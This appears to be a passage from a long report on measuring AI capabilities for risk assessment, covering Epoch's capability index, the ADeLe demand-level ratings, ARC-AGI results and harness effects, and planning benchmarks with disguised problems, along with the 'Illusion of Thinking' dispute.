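An assessor who accepts the general index might want to require extra safeguards for every ten points. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale like a thermometer's, on which one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat, and that the index only appears to have one because of the curve that Epoch chose.

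On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a test is a gain of one unit, and going from 50% to 88% is a gain of two. The second gain is twice as large because of the curve, not because of anything in the models. If Epoch had used the complementary log-log curve, which is also standard in statistics, the second gain would be only about 1.4 times the first. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well.

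Lewis concedes that the choice of curve matters little to the broad picture. Replacing each model's index value with its rank hardly changes the shape of the graph, and values and ranks correlate at about 0.97. He worries more that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark designers target tasks that current models do badly on, so steady progress on the index could reflect steady progress in AI, or uneven progress that the tests' difficulty and range happened to even out. Using the index to distinguish these possibilities requires assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shape, apart from shifting and stretching, which Lewis finds dubious.

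This criticism does not undermine the findings on hazardous knowledge, because Ren and colleagues used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. It does weaken claims about amounts. The claim that ten more points of general capability bring a certain increase in hacking ability assumes that both scales have equal steps, which may be true of neither. Epoch's domain indices cannot even show whether hacking skill is growing faster than general skill, because Epoch rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A developer could still use the general index as a trigger, and run tests for hazardous skills on any model that ranks above every model it has tested before. That rule depends only on the order of the models, though it would miss a model whose hazardous skills were greater than its general score would predict.

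## Predicting performance on untested tasks from their demands

An index value compares a model with other models, but an assessor often needs to know whether a model can do a particular task that it has not been tried on, and perhaps should not be. An average score is little help, because a model that gets 80% on a mathematics exam may either solve or fail the next problem. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates how much of each ability a task demands, estimates how much of each ability the model has, and compares the two. Its collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

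### Eighteen scales

Eleven of the scales are for abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal expression, picking out relevant information, and working out what other people think. Five are for knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. The last two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorized the answer to a common one. Volume is how much work the question involves. For example, ten easy additions marked as a single answer are harder to get right than one addition, but they need no more mathematics. A nineteenth rating covers how hard it would be to guess the answer.

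Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+" and has a rubric that describes every level in plain words with three examples. For example, in one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in a thousand at level 4. The formal version imagines random groups of 10, 100, 1,000 people and so on. A question is at level L if 10^L is the smallest group size at which at least 95% of groups contain someone who gets it right. (The paper has "highest" where it must mean lowest, because a larger group always does at least as well.) If a share p of people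 can answer the question, the condition is

1 − (1 − p)^(10^L) ≥ 0.95

Level 3 therefore covers tasks that about 0.3% to 3% of people could do, a tenfold range. Zhou and colleagues based the rule on education statistics and left proper calibration to future work.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question, and settled their larger differences in a meeting. The agreement index is 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It averaged 0.83 among the humans and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because by the usual formula two raters who differ by one level on every question of a six-level scale would still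 score 0.83. GPT-4o's ratings are usually within one level of the human consensus, but one level means a tenfold difference in how many people could do the task.

### Ability profiles

To estimate a model's ability on a scale, Zhou and colleagues record the share of questions it gets right at each level. They leave out any question that demands more on another scale, because the model might fail it for that reason. Then they fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results and use the area under it as the ability estimate, which is close to the level at which the model gets half the questions right. A model with an ability of 4 therefore fails about half the questions at level 4.

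Llama 3.1 405B, for example, correctly answered 62% of the questions that qualified for the natural-science scale, and its ability was estimated at 4.3. If the test had contained hundreds of copies of each level-5 question, the model's average would have dropped below 40%, but its estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change that estimate either. Under the item response theory behind Epoch's index, by contrast, every estimate depends on the other models and tests in the table.

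The profiles can explain results that seem to contradict each other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scores 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. People cite all of these as tests of reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while hard OlymMATH questions demand around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH questions but also demands scientific knowledge, and the model does slightly worse on it. An assessor of dual-use risk should treat a failure of knowledge differently from a failure of reasoning, because an attacker may be able to look up the missing knowledge.

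A benchmark's name does not reliably indicate which abilities it demands. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and found that none both covered a wide range of demands on the abilities it was meant to measure and kept other demands low. For example, a civil service exam described as a test of logical reasoning met their threshold for variation only in the knowledge of applied and social science it required.

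They profiled 15 models, all now old: six from OpenAI, from Babbage-002 to o1; five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters; and four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models that work through a chain of thought before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, and this held even for a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on most scales.

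This comparison separates size from general skill, which the correlations with WMDP could not do because the two rose together. It suggests that a developer can improve a model's reasoning a good deal without making it larger, so a safeguard based on size alone could miss the change. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) per answer and the others only 2,000, so some of the difference may be due to elicitation.

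### One ability too few

In their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give an example with four abilities. The model's profile is (1, 2, 4, 2) and the task's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that the model will fail because its second ability, at 2, is below the task's demand of 4.

The paper's supplement contains a formula that turns such margins into probabilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues subtract each demand from the matching ability and put the margin through the logistic curve that Epoch's index uses, with a slope of 1. For the example, this gives:

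| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success on this ability alone | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The four chances must still be combined into one prediction. If success depends only on the model's weakest ability, its chance is 12%, while the ordinary average of the four is 67%. Zhou and colleagues tried three kinds of average on their data, and the one that best separated successes from failures lies between the ordinary average and the geometric mean. They chose this example to illustrate failure, but their best simple formula, without its term for guessing, gives the model a 57% chance of success.

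The verbal explanation and the average differ on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Sometimes it can, as when someone who cannot make out a friend's face recognizes her by her voice. But a translator who does not know the language will fail, however well she reasons. This matters for a dual-use assessment because the second ability is a bottleneck under the verbal explanation, but only one factor among several under the average. In the example, raising the model's second ability from 2 to 4 would ease the bottleneck, lifting the chance of success on that ability to 50%. Cutting the task's demand from 4 to 1 instead, perhaps by having a person do the hard part, would lift it to 73%.

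For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model rather than choosing a formula. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained each one on the 19 ratings of each question and on whether the model had answered it correctly. The forest predicts new results without using the model's ability profile, which serves to explain the model's results.

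### Predictions for new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the forests on unseen questions from familiar tasks, on whole tasks held out of training, and on whole benchmarks held out of training. They report discrimination and calibration error, each averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. Discrimination is the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

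The table compares the forests with a much cruder method from the supplement. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was on a scale from 1 to 5 and predicted success from that one number. (Two of the supplement's captions swap new tasks and new benchmarks; the rows below follow the main text.)

| Questions from | 19 ratings: discrimination | 19 ratings: calibration error | One difficulty rating: discrimination | One difficulty rating: calibration error |
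|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The paper mainly compares the forests with predictors that read the questions' text. A Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned for the purpose matched the forests' discrimination on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and a simpler predictor based on word meanings fell to 0.74. Both lost much more than the forests on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over between subjects, and that the text predictors partly learned what their training questions looked like.

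The single difficulty rating is a stronger baseline. On new benchmarks, using 19 ratings instead improves discrimination by only 0.05, though it more than halves the calibration error. The new-benchmark row is the most relevant for assessing harmful tasks, because a harmful task is likely to be at least as unfamiliar as a new benchmark. A discrimination of 0.75 means that, given one success and one failure, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

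On new benchmarks, the predictions are also less reliable for the most accurate models than for GPT-4o. When the study was repeated with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, discrimination on these benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o, 0.71 for o1-mini and 0.67 for o1, the most accurate model tested. A single difficulty rating from GPT-4o predicted o1's performance equally well. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute the problem to a shortage of questions that challenge the best models.

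A small calibration error grows when an assessor multiplies predictions along a chain of steps. In the earlier example, ten independent steps, each with a predicted 0.9 chance of success, gave a 35% chance of overall success. The true figure is 22% if every prediction is 0.04 too high, and 54% if every prediction is 0.04 too low.

### Choosing stand-in tasks by their demands

Zhou and colleagues suggest using the profiles in safety audits and to direct red-teamers to a model's weak points. None of their 20 benchmarks tests a hazardous skill, so the use described here, choosing stand-ins for harmful tasks, is a proposal rather than a tested method. An assessor would proceed as follows:

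1. Take the threat model and list the steps that an AI model might carry out.
2. Have people with permission to see those steps rate their demands with the rubrics.
3. Find or write harmless tasks with the same ratings.
4. Run the model on the harmless tasks, with as much elicitation as a capable attacker could manage, and record how often it succeeds.

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a model could reorganise its deliveries of chilled food when a van breaks down, but cannot test the model on this task. The model would have to read many messages, work out which deliveries are still possible, and produce a new schedule. The ratings below are invented.

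| Task | Picking out relevant information | Logical reasoning | Quantitative reasoning | Applied-science knowledge | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise the deliveries (the target) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reschedule school exams after a hall floods | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer a quiz on storing chilled food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Plan one van's route through three villages | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

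The exam timetable is a better stand-in for the charity's deliveries than the quiz or the route because it has the same demands, even though the quiz and the route are about food and vans. If the model gets 95% of the quiz right, plans 90% of the routes correctly and produces a workable timetable 60% of the time, the charity should expect a success rate of about 60% for its deliveries. Choosing a test by its subject could cause the same mistake in a dual-use assessment, such as inferring from a quiz on hazardous biology that a model can organise a laboratory project.

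The charity can also vary one demand at a time. It might give the model a list of rooms and pupils instead of a pile of messages, which would lower the first rating from 3 to 1. If success then rises from 60% to 85%, sorting the messages was a large part of the difficulty, and a volunteer who sorted them first could help the model succeed much more often. In a threat model, the same comparison would show which skill an attacker would have to supply, and the assessor could then ask whether that kind of attacker has it.

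Harmless stand-ins also make results easier to interpret. A model has no reason to refuse to rearrange an exam timetable, so the result does not mix skill with willingness, as AgentHarm scores do. The result is therefore no evidence about whether the model's safeguards would hold, and it does not show what the model would do unprompted. Zhou and colleagues hope that others will add scales for such propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

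The proposal is easy to test when the target task is harmless too. Researchers could use results on the timetables to predict success on the deliveries, then run the deliveries to check the prediction. If the model succeeds on 60% of the timetables but only 30% of the deliveries, the deliveries must require something that the ratings missed, such as noticing that a driver has stopped answering the phone. Testing many such pairs, from many subjects, would show how far researchers can trust a match in ratings. Without those tests, success on a stand-in is weak evidence about a harmful task, which may have demands that nobody rated.

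### What the ratings leave out

The evidence for ADeLe comes from text questions with one correct answer. To keep marking reliable, Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that call for long passages or allow several valid answers. Plans and explanations usually do both, so the results support the method much better for reasoning than for planning or explanation. The models also answered each question in one go, without tools, anyone to consult, or a chance to see a plan fail and change it.

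The scales have the same gaps. None rates planning as such, or persistence, the ability to keep working towards a goal after setbacks. The volume scale covers the amount of work in a task, but a model could complete a lot of routine work and still give up or repeat itself when something unexpected happens. The verbal expression scale covers producing text, whether or not a listener can act on it. Zhou and colleagues intend the list to grow, and they would add a scale for an ability if many conceivable tasks would demand a lot of that ability and little of those already on the list. Persistence seems to pass this test, since a long, dull search needs plenty of it and hardly any logic. Rating how much persistence a task demands from a written description would be harder, because people often discover how many setbacks a project involves only by attempting it.

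Errors by the rating model could bias a risk assessment towards underestimating what an AI system can do. Among the 900 questions that humans also rated, Zhou and colleagues found no case in which GPT-4o's rating was two or more levels below the human consensus, but their examples include five in which it was two or more levels above. In one, GPT-4o rated a basic question about the results of fertilisation 4 for applied-science knowledge, while the humans rated it 0. If a rater overstates the demands of a harmful step in this way, assessors will predict that the system fails at something it can do. Matching reduces the problem if the rater overstates the demands of the stand-ins equally, but its errors may differ between a laboratory procedure and an exam timetable.

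A commercial model may also decline to rate hazardous material. Even in this harmless collection, 0.9% of questions were dropped because GPT-4o gave no usable rating, sometimes after OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the question. An assessor could run an open-weight model on a private machine instead, which would also keep descriptions of harmful steps away from an outside company. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus nearly as well as GPT-4o did, at 0.83.

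The most serious limit for assessing current models is at the top of the scale. The collection has few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best of the 15 models already had abilities beyond 5 on some scales. Those values are extrapolations that assume every model's success falls to zero at level 20. The label "5+" also covers everything from a problem that one person in ten thousand can solve to one that nobody has solved, so two tasks that share it may have little in common. If the hardest step in a threat model is at that level, a matching rating is almost no help in choosing a stand-in task.

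## Tests on unfamiliar puzzles and altered planning problems

ADeLe accounts for memorization by rating how unusual each question is. Some researchers instead try to prevent it by using problems the model is unlikely to have seen. If the model still solves them, it has transferred something from its training, though it can be hard to tell what.

### Three ways to make a test unfamiliar

A tester can have a program generate fresh instances of a known problem, disguise the problem, or invent new rules.

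Generating new instances of a known problem is the easiest way to make a test unfamiliar. A program that changes the numbers in an arithmetic problem can produce any number of versions that have never been online. A model can't solve them by recalling an answer, but it can still recall a method, so the test doesn't show whether it could have worked out the method itself. In the same way, someone who learned long division by heart can divide any two numbers, whether or not she could have devised the procedure.

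Testers can disguise a known puzzle by changing its wording but keeping its structure. In an old riddle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. A tester could rewrite it as a problem about driving three quarrelsome relatives to a wedding. A model could no longer rely on the word "goat" to find the solution, but it could still reuse the old answer if it detects the same structure.

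Puzzles with new rules do the most to rule out recall, because there is no old solution to remember and the solver has to work out how the puzzle behaves. But people tend to invent similar puzzles, so a model that has practised on thousands in one genre may be good at that genre and little else. Hand-made puzzles also take a lot of work to replace if they leak into training data, whereas a program can generate more instances.

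### ARC-AGI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than the skills it already has. A chess program that has played millions of games is very skilled, but a child who plays a passable game after one afternoon has learned far more per game. By this definition, a high score means little unless the tester knows how much practice and prior knowledge went into it.

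Chollet published a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the whole series. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. Here is an invented task of the same kind, much smaller than the real ones, with numbers for colours and dots for empty cells:

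```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
2 . .      . . .      . 4 .      . . .      . 6 .      ? ? ?
. . 5  ->  . . .      . . .  ->  . 4 .      6 . .  ->  ? ? ?
. . .      2 . 5      . 7 .      . 7 .      . . 1      ? ? ?
```

Coloured cells fall until they land on the floor or on another cell, so the answer is two empty rows above a row of 6 6 1. Real grids can have up to 30 cells on each side. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set from 2025, and its tasks may require applying several rules in sequence.

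For years, language models did badly on these puzzles however much text they trained on. The winning entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose quickly once models began to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

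Contamination may account for some of that rise, even though the official test puzzles are private. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few private ones would be truly new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports a sign that frontier models have seen a lot of ARC data. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the test puzzles or how much the knowledge helped.

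### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell, or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there, changing the plan when a move has an unexpected effect. Playing these games is closer to planning as defined earlier than writing out a plan is, because the game responds to the player's moves.

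Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". They also checked for pairs of games that were too alike, meaning that one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. For most levels, they required that random play win no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The 110 private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind.

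The scoring follows from Chollet's definition. It counts the actions a player takes, including the ones spent exploring, and compares them with those of a fairly good human newcomer:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

The score for each level is capped slightly above human efficiency, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15, so a model that matched the human on the first two levels and then got stuck would score 20%.

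A model can therefore score very low despite partial success. It would score 0.5% if it completed the first level of every five-level game with about 3.7 times as many actions as the human. It would also score 0.5% if it completed only the first level of one game in every 13, with as many actions as the human.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games reflects how it chose them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept those that at least two people finished. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

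### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under the original scoring rule. Under the foundation's April revision, its score is 0.50%, the highest at release. Within six months, a model had almost finished the test, though how close it came depends on the harness.

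| Model | Result from | ARC Prize's standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 come from a news report by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The report also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, the best standard-harness result so far.

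ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two columns. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarizes a long game instead of dropping the beginning. This difference matters a great deal for a model that does most of its reasoning in hidden text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move because the official harness discarded its reasoning from earlier moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as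 much output.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort point the same way.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning helps Astra little when it has access to its earlier reasoning. In the standard harness, which discards hidden reasoning, more reasoning helps a lot, though Astra does better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Most of Astra's failures in the standard harness can't be due to an inability to work out the rules or plan a route, because the same model did both when it had access to its earlier reasoning.

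A harness can raise a model's score by supplying part of the solution. In March the foundation tested harnesses whose builders had worked from three of the public games. With one built at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The builders had supplied a strategy that worked for some games, so the score measured their ingenuity as well as the model's. The settings that OpenAI used contain no strategy for ARC, and any customer can switch them on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting such general settings while ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark.

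An assessor needs both columns. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is the better guide to progress over time, and Astra's 62.7% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% on the provider's harness with that 7.8%, including launch coverage that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected. But an attacker will use whatever setting works best, so the provider's harness is the better test of what the model can do. A test with only the standard harness would have missed more than a third of the available score. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 55 games instead of $26,000.

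At maximum effort in the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By Chollet's measure, which leaves out computation, it learned these games more efficiently than people do. The 55 games cost $19,000, or roughly $340 each, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each they finished. Paying for a model that thinks longer and tries less often may well be worthwhile when a mistake has serious consequences, as when a failed intrusion alerts the defenders.

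Giving models games with new rules guards against memorization of particular puzzles much better than against practice with that type of puzzle. The foundation had previewed an early version in summer 2025, according to The Decoder, so developers could have built thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports some evidence on this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, about level with two rivals, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on the genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. The Witness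 results are not evidence about Astra, and the private ARC games differ from the public ones by design, so practice on the public format alone would not make 99.9% easy to reach.

### Stacking blocks under other names

Planning research has a longer history of tests in which a computer can check every answer. Researchers write the problem in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. Another gives the starting position and the goal. A plan is a list of actions, and a program checks whether each action is allowed and whether the last one reaches the goal.

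The best-known problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one at a time. PlanBench, published in 2023 by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, tests language models on small Blocksworld problems and also on disguised ones, where other words replace the names of the actions and relations. This invented example shows the idea, with random strings as the disguise:

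| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A. A and B are on the table. B and C are clear. The hand is empty. | mv wopf qe. qe and zk are nulp. zk and mv are trel. brin. |
| Goal | A is on B. | qe wopf zk. |
| One of the rules | You can unstack x from y if x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty. You then hold x, and y is clear. | You can dask x y if x wopf y, x is trel and brin. You then slev x, and y is trel. |
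| Plan | Unstack C from A. Put down C. Pick up A. Stack A on B. | dask mv qe. fumb mv. ghiv qe. lonz qe zk. |

The two problems are identical for a traditional planning program, which never uses the meaning of a name. A person could solve the right-hand version with a pencil, but would find it slow and irritating. If a model solves the left-hand version and fails the right-hand one, it was relying on prior information about blocks and hands as well as the stated rules.

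Early models failed in this way. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued from such results that language models do not plan. In his view, they produce text that resembles plans they have read, which may be correct when the problem is familiar, but they don't work through the consequences of each action. A 2024 position paper by him and his colleagues nevertheless proposed using the models to suggest ideas that other software would check. According to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), Stechly and colleagues found that models were poor at correcting their own plans and that asking them to reason step by step helped only a little.

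If the argument is right, success should collapse when the words change, so later models could disprove it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested this on much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They took eight types of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, elevator control and deliveries by lorry, and generated 45 new instances of each. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than a thousand steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. For comparison, they also ran three traditional planners, with 30 minutes per problem. LAMA is the usual baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the competition.

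| | Solved, plain (of 360) | Solved, disguised (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 (6%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 (44%) | 93 (26%) |
| GPT-5 | 205 (57%) | 152 (42%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 (65%) | 203 (56%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 (68%) | 231 (64%) |
| LAMA | 204 (57%) | 204 (57%) |
| DecStar | 227 (63%) | 227 (63%) |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 (65%) | 234 (65%) |

GPT-4.1 fits Kambhampati's description, since it solved a few plain problems and no disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro does not, since it solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised, and nearly as many disguised ones as the best traditional planner. However, it reasoned at much greater length on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

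Several of the models' plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a correct elevator plan of 1,729 steps. If a model's errors were independent, it would have to get each step right 99.96% of the time to have an even chance of writing a plan that long without a mistake. Elevator plans are repetitive, which makes this easier, but a model that only produced plausible next steps would still be very unlikely to succeed.

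The lead over the traditional planners is less secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the 360 problems than Scorpion Maidu, with a single attempt at each. The lead also depends on two types of problem with repetitive solutions, making sandwiches and collecting spanners. Without those two, Scorpion Maidu solves 181 of the remaining 270 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 156. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, the model solved 16 of 45 and LAMA solved 34. The planners also need much less computing power, typically taking seconds on one ordinary processor core, and they remain well ahead when the task is to find the shortest plan instead of any plan that works.

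Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it often saw through the disguise. It regularly recognized four of the eight types of problem from their structure, for example identifying a disguised puzzle about pushing boxes as the video game Sokoban, but it never recognized the other four. The results give no sign that its success depended on recognition, since it should then have done much worse on the types it did not recognize. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved from 141 to 134 among the unrecognized types, and from 104 to 97 among the recognized ones. Differences this small may be chance, as the model did slightly better on the lorry deliveries when they were disguised.

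A model may also apply a known method without naming the problem. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This well-known approach works for any instance, so testing on new instances does not rule it out. Using a standard method is not poor planning, since human experts do the same, but it is weaker evidence that the model could find a method for a problem with no known one.

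PDDL problems also leave out much of what makes planning difficult for people. The files list every possible action and all its effects, and nothing unexpected happens while the plan is running. Traditional planners have exploited such descriptions for decades. Before using a planner, a person must turn a messy situation into a formal description, and a language model might add most to existing tools at this step. Corrêa and colleagues mention handling incomplete descriptions as a strength of language models, but their experiment did not test it.

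### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, used puzzles that a program can make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, which resembles the wolf and goat riddle but has pairs of actors and agents who must share a boat.

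*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study of both puzzles, summarizes Apple's findings. On small puzzles, models that answered directly often did better than reasoning models. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models' success collapsed, and past that point they produced less reasoning even on harder puzzles. The Apple researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning.

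Critics replied that the test required too much writing. A puzzle with 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, and the models had to list every one. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the same puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though the comment describes its tests as preliminary.

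The comment also objects to using the number of moves as a measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi is long, but each move follows from a simple rule. A shorter problem can be harder if there are many options at each step and most of them lead nowhere. A collapse on a long puzzle may therefore reflect nothing more than accumulated slips. If a model made one random mistake per thousand moves, its chance of a perfect solution would fall like this:

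| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

A graph of these figures would appear to show a sudden breakdown, even though the model reasons equally well at every puzzle size. But slips do not explain why the models reasoned less on the larger puzzles. The models may have judged that a full list was not worth attempting, or they may have given up.

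Neither side's experiment quite settles whether the models were reasoning. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have written it from memory. The Apple researchers instead gave the models the method, so that they only had to carry it out. This did not help on the Tower of Hanoi or on a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers, where success collapsed after fewer moves. The checkers result is better evidence of a weakness in the models of early 2025, because it doesn't depend on enormous lists of moves. River Crossing is weaker evidence than it seemed, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The Apple researchers answer that the models had already failed on smaller versions.

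GPT-5 and Gemini later wrote long plans, which is evidence against a general inability to carry out hundreds of steps. But the later study tested different models on different problems, so it does not show that the 2025 models already had this ability.

### From still puzzles to games

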